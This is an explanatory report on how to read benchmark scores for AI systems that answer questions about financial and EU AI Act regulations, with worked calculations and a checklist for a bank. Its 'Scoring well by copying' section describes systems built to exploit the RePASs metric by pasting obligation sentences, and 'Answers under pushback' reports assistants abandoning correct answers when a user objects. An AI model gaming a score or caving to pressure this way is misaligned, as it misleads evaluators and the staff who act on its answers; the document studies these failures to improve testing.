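A Recall@10 of 0.774 means the search missed 22.6% of the passages it should have found, or about 840 of 3,733. The search aid in the previous section needed a miss rate below 10%, so this system would fail by a wide margin if the bank's questions resembled ObliQA's.

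Some of the 840 misses are harmless. Malviya and colleagues found provisions in the Abu Dhabi rules that repeat each other word for word under different numbers. If a search returns a duplicate of the official answer, the benchmark counts it as a miss, but the user still has the right text, though perhaps not the right citation.

The score also overstates how well the search works in other ways. The Saturday case needs three paragraphs: the deadline, the weekend extension and the exception for banks. If a search finds each one with a probability of 0.774, independently of the others, it finds all three only 46% of the time. The new split removed some of the questions that need several passages, so the score gives more weight to easier ones. When Gokhan and Briscoe ran keyword search on only multi-passage questions, Recall@10 fell from 0.761 to 0.561. The score also counts a passage as found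 if it is among the top ten, even if the filter described earlier then drops it before the language model can read it.

The score doesn't show which passages are missing. The misses may well include a disproportionate number of exceptions like paragraph 5, which share few words with the question, but Deußer and colleagues don't report how many do. A bank that can get the list of misses would probably learn more from reading fifty of them than from a more precise score.

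### How RePASs scores an answer

Gokhan and colleagues designed a separate score for the written answer, called RePASs:

RePASs = (support − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) / 3

To score support, an inference model compares every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the passages and estimates the probability that the passage sentence supports the answer sentence. Each answer sentence keeps its highest probability, and the support score is the average of these. The contradiction score uses the same method with the probability that the passage sentence contradicts the answer sentence.

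Coverage is the share of the passage's obligations that the answer implies. A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations, and for each one, a second inference model estimates the probability that a sentence of the answer implies it. An obligation counts as covered if that probability exceeds 0.7.

Adding one and dividing by three keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also means that an answer scores at least 0.33 unless it contradicts the passages. For example, "Please consult your compliance department" has almost no support in the passages and neither contradicts nor covers anything in them, so it scores about (0 − 0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33.

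Gokhan and colleagues also scored answers that the regulator's own experts had written to real questions. These got 0.810, which the researchers treat as a rough upper limit for an automated system. Coverage was perfect, support was 0.76 and contradiction was 0.33. The experts are unlikely to have contradicted their own rulebook that much, so a good part of the 0.33 probably comes from mistakes by the small inference model.

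The formula uses neither the question nor a reference answer, as Malviya and colleagues note, so a well-supported answer to a different question can score just as well. In their tests, Deußer and colleagues compared answers with the passages the search returned, whether or not these were the right ones. The grounded but wrong answer "noon on Monday" could therefore get close to full marks, and the 22.6% of passages that the search missed do not lower the answer score.

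A correct answer can also get a low score. The time "14:00 on Saturday" comes from combining a four-hour limit with the facts of the case. No sentence in the regulation contains it, so the inference model may find little support for it. Malviya and colleagues similarly suspect that their Llama model's support score was low (0.215) because the model merged facts from several sentences.

### An answer written without the rulebook

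Deußer and colleagues ran a closed-book control to find out how much of the score came from retrieval. They gave two of their models the same questions and instructions but no passages, then scored the answers against the passages that the search had found. The table shows these results alongside those of the best-scoring model in the study.

| Model | Passages given | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
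|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |

For Qwen2.5-7B the calculation is:

- With passages: (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) / 3 = 0.669, which the paper gives as 0.668, presumably because it rounded the components.
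- Without passages: (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) / 3 = 0.657.

Taking away the entire rulebook costs the model 0.011. Yet these are the answers mentioned earlier, which misstated obligations and cited nothing.

The two scores are close because a drop in contradiction offsets most of the losses in coverage and support. Without passages, coverage falls by 0.132 and support by 0.011, but contradiction also falls, by 0.108, which raises the score. The net loss is 0.035, or about 0.012 after dividing by three.

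The contradiction score falls when answers are vague, because they make few specific claims that a passage could contradict. "Firms should report serious incidents to their regulator promptly" conflicts with nothing in the Commission's regulation. It also gets decent support, because only one sentence in the passages has to agree with it, and ten passages about reporting probably contain one. An answer that specifies a deadline, a type of firm and an exception has three details that the inference model could flag as conflicts, correctly or not.

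Misstated duties can go undetected in the same way. Suppose an answer says "a bank must report a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it", omitting the four-hour limit after classification, which decides the Saturday case. The regulation contains a 24-hour limit, so the sentence would probably count as supported. A model that compares one sentence at a time does not treat a missing condition as a contradiction, so the omission lowers the answer's score only under coverage.

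These runs covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, compared with 150 in the runs with passages, so the exact gap of 0.011 means little. Deußer and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank systems by RePASs alone and that every published score should come with a closed-book result.

That also affects how to read the researchers' other findings. Training an adapter raised Qwen's score from 0.668 to 0.725, Teuken's from 0.673 to 0.713 and Gemma-2-2B's from 0.594 to 0.666. Training on fewer than 200 examples raised Qwen's score about five times as much as access to the rules did. Coverage rose and contradiction fell for all three models, so the answers probably improved in some respects, but the researchers call this a gain in RePASs rather than in grounding.

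### A higher score from weaker support

DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the highest overall score in the study, 0.735, without any extra training, even though it has the lowest support and the highest contradiction of the five models. Its support is 0.201 lower than Qwen's and its contradiction is 0.176 higher, but its coverage is 0.576 higher. The formula weights all three equally, so the gain in coverage outweighs the two losses.

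Deußer and colleagues explain that the model lists obligations exhaustively. It covers 88% of the obligations in its passages, compared with 30% for Qwen, but much of what it writes has no direct support in any single passage.

Which of the two is better depends on the job. An analyst drafting a gap analysis might prefer the long list, because deleting a wrong item is easier than noticing a missing one. The list is worse for staff who act on the answer. The single score doesn't show which kind of answer a system gives, which is a good reason to ask for the component scores. Coverage also counts every obligation in the retrieved passages, including irrelevant ones, so an answer can score higher by reciting them.

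### Scoring well by copying

If coverage and support bring a high score, the easiest way to get one is to copy the passages. Several teams did so in the 2025 competition, in which organisers scored answers to 446 unpublished questions. Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, describe three systems from the Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB) team:

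- The first took the classifier that RePASs uses to recognise obligations, ran it on the retrieved passages, and strung the resulting sentences together. No language model wrote anything. It scored 0.947, well above the regulator's experts.
- The second had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of those obligations as part of an answer to the question. The text was more readable, but the score fell to 0.562.
- The third had GPT-4o write several answers, kept the one with the best RePASs score, removed sentences that seemed to contradict the passages, and inserted missing obligations. It scored 0.639.

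The team built the first system as a demonstration and calls its score dubious. Two other teams scored higher, at 0.973 and 0.971. One of them, Malviya and colleagues, pasted whole passages together in one of their tests. They also prove that copying earns the maximum score of 1 if every sentence supports itself and no two sentences in the rulebook conflict. When they used a model to judge which answers were better, it chose those of an ordinary Llama model, which had scored only 0.41 on RePASs.

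For the bank's search aid, a list of relevant obligations copied word for word is close to ideal. But it leaves the user to work out what applies, which an answering system is supposed to do.

The third AUEB system is more like what a bank would meet in practice, because it produced readable answers and its developers weren't trying to fool anyone. But when they tested its steps separately, picking the answer with the highest RePASs score from several raised the average from 0.506 to 0.611. Some of that gain may be real, but some will come from answers that happen to suit the inference model's quirks. RePASs can't separate the two because the developers used it to select the answers. Developers who use a score to build a system need a different one to test it.

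In *Shared Task RIRAG-2025*, their review of the competition, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that RePASs can't deal properly with verbatim copying and doesn't assess fluency. They plan to add penalties for copied text and use language models to judge the writing. These changes would stop systems from pasting passages, but developers could still tune for the new formula. Model judges also miss faults. Rakhmasari and colleagues found that theirs gave the highest marks to a model that cited three times as many sources, most of them unsupported.

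### What a good score establishes

A good retrieval score shows that a search system can match clearly worded questions to the right part of a rulebook. Scores also help people choose between search systems if the systems ran on the same questions and the gap between their scores is large.

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems on about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each of four document collections. When they changed only the search settings, the systems ranked in a similar order on both kinds of question, although scores on the human questions were consistently lower. When they changed the language model that writes the answer, the two rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. They compared only four search settings and five models, so this pattern may not always hold.

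A bank could therefore use ObliQA results to shortlist search methods, but they are a poor basis for choosing a language model. The gap between keyword search (0.678) and the three-step system (0.774) is large enough to make their ranking useful, at least for rulebooks like Abu Dhabi's. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a search that fails on long questions in the rulebook's own vocabulary is unlikely to do better on short, vague ones.

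A model can get a good answer score and still give an answer that is wrong for the firm that asked. High coverage shows only that the model restates the obligations it receives, which is useful, and high support shows only that its sentences resemble sentences in the passages.

### Checking a published score

The following checks apply to any benchmark score for questions about a rulebook. Readers can do most of them with only the paper or a few emails to the vendor.

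1. Find out who wrote the questions. If a model generated them from passages, collect thirty questions from the compliance team's inbox, unedited, and run the search on those as well. Include some that the rulebook doesn't answer.

2. Ask which documents the developers used for training and which for testing. "We used a held-out test set" is not enough, because ObliQA's original test set was held out too. Then ask which questions they used to choose settings. If these were the test questions, expect a somewhat lower score on new ones.

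3. Ask for the closed-book result. It takes an afternoon to produce, since the only change is to leave the passages out. If the score hardly moves, either the model already knows the rules or the score can't detect grounding. Reading ten of the closed-book answers against the rulebook will usually settle which.

4. Get the components and recompute the total. Compare them only within one study. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 0.466 with keyword search, and in the 2026 study the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.668. Nearly all of the gap is in support, 0.308 against 0.894. The studies used different questions and passages, and perhaps slightly different software, so this is no evidence that the small model writes better answers.

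5. Check which model wrote the answers, including its size and whether the developers compressed it. As explained earlier, answer scores don't carry over from one model to another, and those in the 2026 study come from compressed models of 2 to 12 billion parameters.

6. Count the questions. For a share, such as Recall@10, the margin of error is at most about 1/√*n*, which is 8 percentage points for 150 questions and 3 for 1,000. For an average such as RePASs, it depends on how much the scores of individual answers vary. If they typically differ from the average by 0.15, a run of 150 questions has a margin of about 0.024, more than twice the gap between Qwen with and without the rulebook. Questions from only a few documents widen the margin further.

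7. Find out what the experts checked. The regulator's experts reviewed ObliQA's questions and passages, and others wrote the answers that gave RePASs its upper limit, but no expert graded the answers of the models in the 2026 study. A bank can fill this gap on a small scale. Give two specialists thirty answers in random order, half of them closed-book, without saying which are which, and ask whether they would let a colleague act on each one. If the specialists reject most of the closed-book answers and the published score rates them as highly as the rest, the bank should disregard that score when it chooses a product.

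## Comparing products on open questions about a regulation

A bank choosing between products needs to know whether their answers are right, and RePASs can't show that because it only compares an answer with the passages the search returned. A better test is to ask questions that an expert has already answered. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) did this in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, where their EU AI Act Q&A Challenge tested five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems on 110 open questions. Two of the specialists got higher overall scores than every general system, but mostly because their answers were briefer. The two gave about as many fully correct answers as GPT-5.5 did with simple retrieval.

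### The questions and the contestants

One researcher wrote the questions, basing some on a small language model's suggestions, and another reviewed them. The answer key follows the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment that took effect in July. Each question has a sample answer, a list of articles to cite, and up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet. An easy question asks how the Act defines "risk", and the only criterion is that the answer combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hard one describes a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. Among other things, the answer must identify the rule that decides whether the contractor counts as the system's provider.

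Two of the three general systems searched the web. One used GPT-5.5 and the other was a product the researchers don't name. For the third, the researchers split the Act into passages using the default settings of a standard software library and gave GPT-5.5 five of them per question. All three could look things up, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models already knew about the Act.

The regulatory consultancy regenold ran and paid for the challenge. It contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to take part. They saw three example questions in advance but none of the 110 test questions. After seeing their own results, two of the five chose to stay anonymous. Developers with doubts about their product could decline, so these five may not represent the market. In another test, of legal research tools by the evaluation company Vals AI, at least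 one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*.

### Where the lead came from

The challenge uses eight metrics. Loose correctness is the share of all criteria that the answers meet, and strict correctness is the share of questions whose answer meets every criterion. Citation correctness is the share of expected references that the system cites. It has a loose version, which checks only the article or annex, and a strict version, which also checks the paragraph or point. Two conciseness scores penalize answers longer than the sample answer and references that aren't on the expected list. The other metrics are professional tone and speed.

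The overall score is the geometric mean of the eight:

overall = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈)^(1/8)

The table shows the scores of the two winning specialists and the best general system when given each question on its own. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Metric (%) | Pharos Labs | Ansvar AI | GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose correctness | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
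| Strict correctness | 89.1 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Answer conciseness | 83.1 | 77.3 | 67.2 |
| Loose citation correctness | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Strict citation correctness | 93.9 | 95.7 | 90.5 |
| Citation conciseness | 83.4 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| Tone | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Speed | 94.4 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| Geometric mean of all eight | 91.7 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
| Geometric mean without conciseness | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

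Pharos Labs scores 7.5 points higher than the general system overall, and about two thirds of that lead comes from citing fewer unexpected references. Without the two conciseness metrics, the three systems are level.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on the extra references. Citation conciseness for one question is

expected references / (expected references + extra references).

For the Saturday outage described earlier, the expected references might be paragraphs 1 and 5 of Article 5. An answer that also cites paragraph 4, to explain which extension the bank doesn't get, scores 2/3. Most reviewers would want that citation, but not ten loosely related articles. Pharos Labs finds most of the expected references with a short list, which saves checking time.

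A geometric mean gives equal weight to equal proportional gains, so raising conciseness from 50 to 60 counts as much as raising strict correctness from 80 to 96. A zero on any metric makes the overall score zero. The speed score falls by one point for each second of waiting, so a system that always took longer than 100 seconds would get zero overall even if every answer were perfect. That penalty might suit staff dealing with a live outage, but an analyst drafting a gap analysis can wait ten minutes. A buyer should pick the metrics that matter for the permitted use and read them separately.

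### Citations and tone

A system can answer a question correctly and still cite the wrong provision. Across individual responses, the correlation between answer correctness and citation correctness was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be partly because most answers did well on both, which leaves little variation to correlate.

For a bank, the strict citation score is more useful. All the paragraphs that matter in the Saturday case belong to Article 5, so an answer that cites only paragraph 4, the extension that doesn't apply, gets full marks on the loose score. Neither score measures whether a cited provision supports what the answer says. Virgolin and colleagues left grounding out because they would have needed the passages each product's search returned, and they thought asking for these would deter developers.

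Tone scores did not help distinguish good systems from bad, because the answers passed 99.2% of the tone checks. The anonymous university lab's assistant got only 62% of the questions fully right in the challenge's second mode but scored 100% for tone.

### Answers under pushback

The second mode, called "hard mode", tests whether a system sticks to a correct answer. A scripted conversation about the Act comes before the question. Whether the system's answer is right or wrong, a scripted user then says that it seems wrong and may contain hallucinations, and asks the question again. Only the new answer is scored.

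In the mode that includes an objection, strict correctness fell from 89.1% to 86.4% for Pharos Labs and from 90.3% to 87.0% for Ansvar AI. GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval fell only from 89.4% to 89.1%, which gave it the highest strict correctness in this mode. Some weaker systems improved. The unnamed search product rose from 70.9% to 76.7%, which the researchers attribute to the objection prompting it to fix a poor answer.

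These totals don't show how often a system changed its answer under pressure. If it corrects five wrong answers and abandons five right ones, its score stays the same. A buyer should count the two kinds of change separately and try more specific pressure, such as "my manager says we have until Monday noon".

### How much 110 questions can show

Pharos Labs got 98 of the 110 questions fully right in the easy mode. If they were a random sample of questions about the Act, the Wilson formula would give the range of true success rates that fits this result:

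(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 98/110, n = 110 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 82% to 94%. The scores of all three systems in the table are well inside it.

The ranges published with the scores are much narrower, for example 90.0% to 90.9% for Ansvar AI's strict correctness. They show only how much the marks varied when the model judge marked the same answers three times. Such variation is usually small. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, a judge re-marked 9,045 answers five times, and the average score moved by at most 0.0017. Repeated marking can't show how a product would do on different questions, or whether it would give the same answers again.

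Separate ranges are also a poor way to compare two products that answered the same questions. A paired comparison counts only the questions that one product got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 12 such questions. If the products are equally good, each should get about half of them right, as with coin tosses. A 7 to 5 split could easily happen by chance, but a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time.

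Testing two products on the same questions can make a small lead convincing. Suppose one product gets 104 of 110 right and the other gets 98. If they answered different sets of questions, a gap that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. If they answered the same questions, and the better product got six right that the other missed and missed none that the other got right, the probability drops to about 3%.

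Virgolin and colleagues give each system's total, but not how often any two systems disagreed. Comparing their answers question by question would hardly separate the top three anyway, because their strict correctness scores differ by little more than one question. The challenge is better for identifying weak products. The university lab's assistant got 69 of 110 questions right in the easy mode, which gives an uncertainty range of 53% to 71%, well below the leaders.

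### When the answer key is doubtful

The answer key is doubtful on the two questions that systems failed most often. One asks whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The other asks the same about a system that detects decision-making patterns or deviations. The key requires a clear "no" to both and specifically rejects "not necessarily", which was Pharos Labs' answer to both. Across eight systems, two modes and three judge runs, the judge failed 45 of 48 answers about structuring data and 43 of 48 about detecting patterns.

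The text of the Act is on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Systems for Annex III uses are high-risk by default, but paragraph 3 exempts those that pose no significant risk, under any of four conditions. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a completed human activity;
- detect decision-making patterns, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
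- do preparatory work for an assessment.

The paragraph then says that a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The usual answer about structuring data is "no". The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the question leaves open whether the system profiles anyone. If a bank's system organises loan applicants' data for a credit assessment and also profiles the applicants, a flat "no" could lead the bank to ignore the high-risk rules. The question about patterns also omits human review. Given the Act's wording, "not necessarily" is the better answer to both questions.

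The scripted conversation in hard mode even includes a correct statement of the profiling exception. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. Official guidance may not settle such disputes either, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

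Each question is worth 0.9 points, so a system that failed both only for saying "not necessarily" would gain 1.8 points under a corrected key, more than the gap between the top three systems. The key also penalises hedging on one more of the ten most-failed questions. On most of the others, the systems appear to have made real omissions, such as leaving out data protection law when describing the conditions for using sensitive personal data.

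### What the model judge checks

The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the answer and the criteria, but not the text of the Act. It writes a short assessment and then passes or fails each criterion. It is instructed never to question the criteria, so it would fail the answer "not necessarily" however strong the legal argument for it.

The judge can also miss false claims that no criterion covers. Suppose the criteria for the Saturday case are "14:00 on Saturday" and "the weekend extension doesn't apply to the bank's initial report". An answer could meet both, add the false claim that the bank's final report loses the extension too, and still get full marks. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They found a correlation of 0.5 between strict correctness and conciseness and suggest that longer answers may contain more errors. But the correlation is based on only eight systems, and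 strict correctness doesn't count added errors.

To check the judge, a person reviewed 50 of its decisions, 26 of which came from cases where it had failed an answer or given different verdicts across runs. The reviewer agreed with all 50. In two cases, one of the judge's three runs had given the opposite verdict, so agreement could have been 48 out of 50 with a different draw. Only 35 of the decisions concerned correctness. By the 3/*n* rule, agreement on all 35 supports a disagreement rate below about 9% for that mix of cases. The check shows that the judge applies the criteria as written, but it provides little evidence about whether the criteria are right.

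Lawyers disagree more than the perfect result suggests. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys marked 341 criteria on answers about US law. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, while agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%. The model wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. Errors at that rate could easily reverse a one-question lead between two products.

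### Counting false statements

An older Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), had the opposite limitation. It tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers registered just over 200 questions before running them, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing the results.

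They put each answer into one of three groups:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct and its sources support it.
- **Incomplete:** the tool refuses to answer, or makes correct claims without citing a source.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support it.

The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and the best of them, Lexis+ AI, was accurate on 65%. In one answer, it described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The citation was real, so a test that checked only whether sources exist would have passed the answer.

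These figures are too old to be a guide to the products on sale in late 2026. The marking scheme is still useful, partly because it catches the false additions that the AI Act challenge can miss. But it can miss omissions, because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if everything in it was true, even if it only partly addressed the question. An answer that gives the bank's 24-hour limit but not the four-hour one could pass. A buyer should therefore combine the two approaches by listing what an answer must contain and failing any answer that makes a material false statement.

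Marking this way takes time. People marked every answer, and another marker who independently labelled 48 of them agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time. Getting access to products can also be a problem. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test one of its tools and agreed only after the initial results came out.

### What late-2026 models score

Legal Research Bench gives more current results, although it tests models equipped with the evaluator's search tools, not finished products. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources pass verification. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of 413 questions correctly. Its score fell to 8.7% without search tools, so this measure, unlike RePASs, depends heavily on access to the law.

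Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that the top score on its 208 private test questions had risen to 55.77% by 5 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon held that score, one question ahead of three other models. On administrative and regulatory questions, the category closest to compliance work, the best score was 69.7%. Every model found it harder to answer questions that require reconciling several authorities. A newer version can also score lower than an older one, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with 37.5% against Kimi K3's 46.15%.

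The gap between loose and strict scores can be much larger than in the AI Act challenge. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark in which models produce complete pieces of legal work. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Before this version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, so doubtful answer keys aren't unique to the AI Act challenge. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version in July, and Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. A vendor that claims first place on a benchmark should state the version and date.

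Scores on financial analysts' tasks show a similar gap. In June, no model in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) reached 46% under strict marking, while the best got 57.86% with partial credit. The benchmark predates the newest models.

The AI Act assistants' scores of around 90% don't show that they are better than the models on these leaderboards, because strict scores fall as the number of criteria per question rises. The AI Act questions average about 2.6 criteria, and those in Legal Research Bench about nine. A system that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets a question with three criteria fully right 86% of the time, but one with nine only 63% of the time.

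### Asking the same question again

The AI Act challenge and Legal Research Bench score a single answer to each question in each setting. In a bank, though, several people may ask the same question in different words, and a product may answer it correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote four versions of each task and gave each model six tries at every version. If *c* of *n* tries are right, the chance that *k* tries drawn from them are all right is

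pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that succeeds on five of six tries has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right on four tries at all four versions, they averaged 85.8%. Small differences grew on this stricter measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

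These percentages shouldn't be applied to a rulebook, because most of the tasks involve images and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The distinction between steady and occasional failure still applies. On average, about half of the shortfall came from versions a model failed every time and half from versions it sometimes got right. A tester who asks only once will find the steady failures but miss many of the occasional ones.

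### Building a private question set

A buyer still needs its own questions. Vendors can tune their products to public ones, and questions about the AI Act don't test whether a product gives the correct deadlines for reporting outages under Delegated Regulation 2025/301. Legal Research Bench is a good model. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote its questions and answers, spending about four hours on each item, and at least one other attorney reviewed every item. They used AI only to lightly copyedit the answers. Where the law might change, the question states the date the answer applies to.

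At four hours per question, 60 questions take 240 hours, though simple ones should go faster. The set should include recent questions from staff, questions the rules don't settle, questions with a false premise, and questions where the right answer is "it depends". It helps if the reviewer answers each question before seeing the answer key. If the two experts disagree, they can add the missing fact, accept both answers or drop the question. This would probably have caught the "not necessarily" problem.

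An item for the Saturday case might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Payments went down, we noticed at 7 on Saturday and classed it as major at 10. When do we report?" |
| Applies to | The bank, under the rules in force on a stated date |
| Must contain | 14:00 on Saturday; the weekend extension doesn't apply to the bank's initial report |
| Fails if | It makes any false statement about the bank's duties or relies on a repealed rule |
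| Must cite | Article 5(1) and 5(5) of Delegated Regulation 2025/301 |
| May cite | Article 5(4) |
| Variants | The same outage on a Tuesday; the final report falling due on a Saturday |

The bank should ask every product each question at least three times, all in the same week and each time in a fresh conversation. It should include a general model it already uses, supplied with five retrieved passages per question. In the AI Act challenge, a system like that matched the specialist systems on correctness, so a vendor should show what its product adds.

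Two specialists can then mark the answers without knowing which product wrote them. If that is too much work, a model judge can do the first round. The specialists should check a sample of its passes as well as its fails, because passing a wrong answer is more dangerous than failing a right one. To compare two products, the bank counts the questions that only one of them got right on every try. A score of 54 out of 60 is consistent with a true success rate of about 80% to 95%. That is precise enough to reject a poor product but often not to rank two good ones.

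Running a question on a hosted product reveals it to the vendor, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training or tuning on the questions. The bank should also hold back half of them to retest the product when the vendor changes the underlying model, because the newer version may be worse. If the leading products tie on correctness, the bank can choose by price, citations or speed, or build the simple system itself.

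## Testing whether a compliance verdict depends on the rule

A verdict is harder to check than an answer about a deadline, because "complies" or "violates" doesn't show whether the system used the rule. For the bank that filed its Saturday report at 16:30, a system might answer "violates" because it compared 16:30 with the 14:00 deadline, or because the case description resembles violations in its training data. The verdict is correct either way, so an accuracy score doesn't show which happened. To find out, a tester has to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes with it.

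### Verdicts on the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely language models' verdicts match those of legal experts. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document them, but almost none of this documentation is public. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems, covering eight uses that include credit scoring and hiring. The model first described a system, then planned whether and how the system would breach one of five articles of the Act, and then wrote an excerpt that followed the plan without revealing it. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

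Three legal experts, from a team of six that included law students as well as qualified lawyers, read each excerpt. They rated the probability that the system complied on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models did the same with the same excerpts and the text of the relevant article. The main measure of agreement between a model and the median expert rating was a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (squared differences observed / squared differences expected by chance)

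A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a rating two points off counts four times as much as a rating one point off.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.863, followed by GPT-5 with 0.849. Gemini matched the experts' median rating for 72 excerpts and was more than one point off for only seven. o3 mini had the lowest kappa, 0.624, and was lenient, rating 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Leniency is a bigger concern for a bank than strictness, because a lenient system misses violations. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier.

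The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a different measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually generous. Without those two, agreement rises to 0.786. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Its median is 5, so a model that rated it 1 would get a large penalty even though one expert gave the same rating.

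The 0.863 comes from comparing Gemini with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the 0.651 comes from comparing individuals with each other. The two figures therefore don't show that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer.

### What the excerpts leave out

In AIReg-Bench, a model gets one excerpt about one article, whereas a human assessor can read source code, interview staff and ask follow-up questions. The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini also ruled out violations consisting of false or missing details in the documentation. This makes the excerpts easier to label, but it leaves out the omissions that an assessor has to notice in real files.

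The writing style may also reveal the verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, trained a simple word-count model on the excerpts and their labels, without the text of the Act. Given one compliant and one non-compliant excerpt that weren't in its training data, the model ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A word-count model can't judge whether human oversight is adequate, so it must have relied on vocabulary associated with the labels. A language model could score well the same way, without applying the law.

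Marino and colleagues ran one closed-book control, in which GPT-4o rated the excerpts without the text of the articles. Its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, so the text helped, but most of the agreement remained without it. GPT-4o without the text still did better than o3 mini with it. GPT-4o had probably learned a good deal about the Act in training, so this result doesn't show how much it relied on memory and how much on the excerpts' style.

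### Changing the rule and keeping the case

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues published a more direct test, *Verdict Without the Rule*, in October 2026. They took cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a collection whose labels come from regulators' enforcement texts. They drew 200 cases from each of 20 fields, such as data protection, money laundering and the content policies of online platforms, or all 146 in the smallest field, with equal numbers of complying and violating cases where possible.

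Five models gave a one-word verdict on each case with the correct rule. They then judged the same case again after each of three changes:

- **Deletion:** the prompt contains no rule.
- **Swap:** a rule from another field replaces the correct one.
- **Reversal:** "must" and "shall" become "must not" and "shall not". The researchers skipped rules that contain neither word.

Rule sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the rule changes. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key, so a bank can run the test on its own unlabelled cases.

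| Model | Accuracy with the rule (%) | Accuracy after deletion (%) | Changed by deletion (%) | Changed by swap (%) | Changed by reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 90.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 91.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3 | 91.6 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

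On average, deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts. With the rule, the four general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of cases, and two did slightly better without it. For Mistral-7B, deletion changed about 300 of 3,946 verdicts. It made 120 correct verdicts wrong and corrected the other 180 or so.
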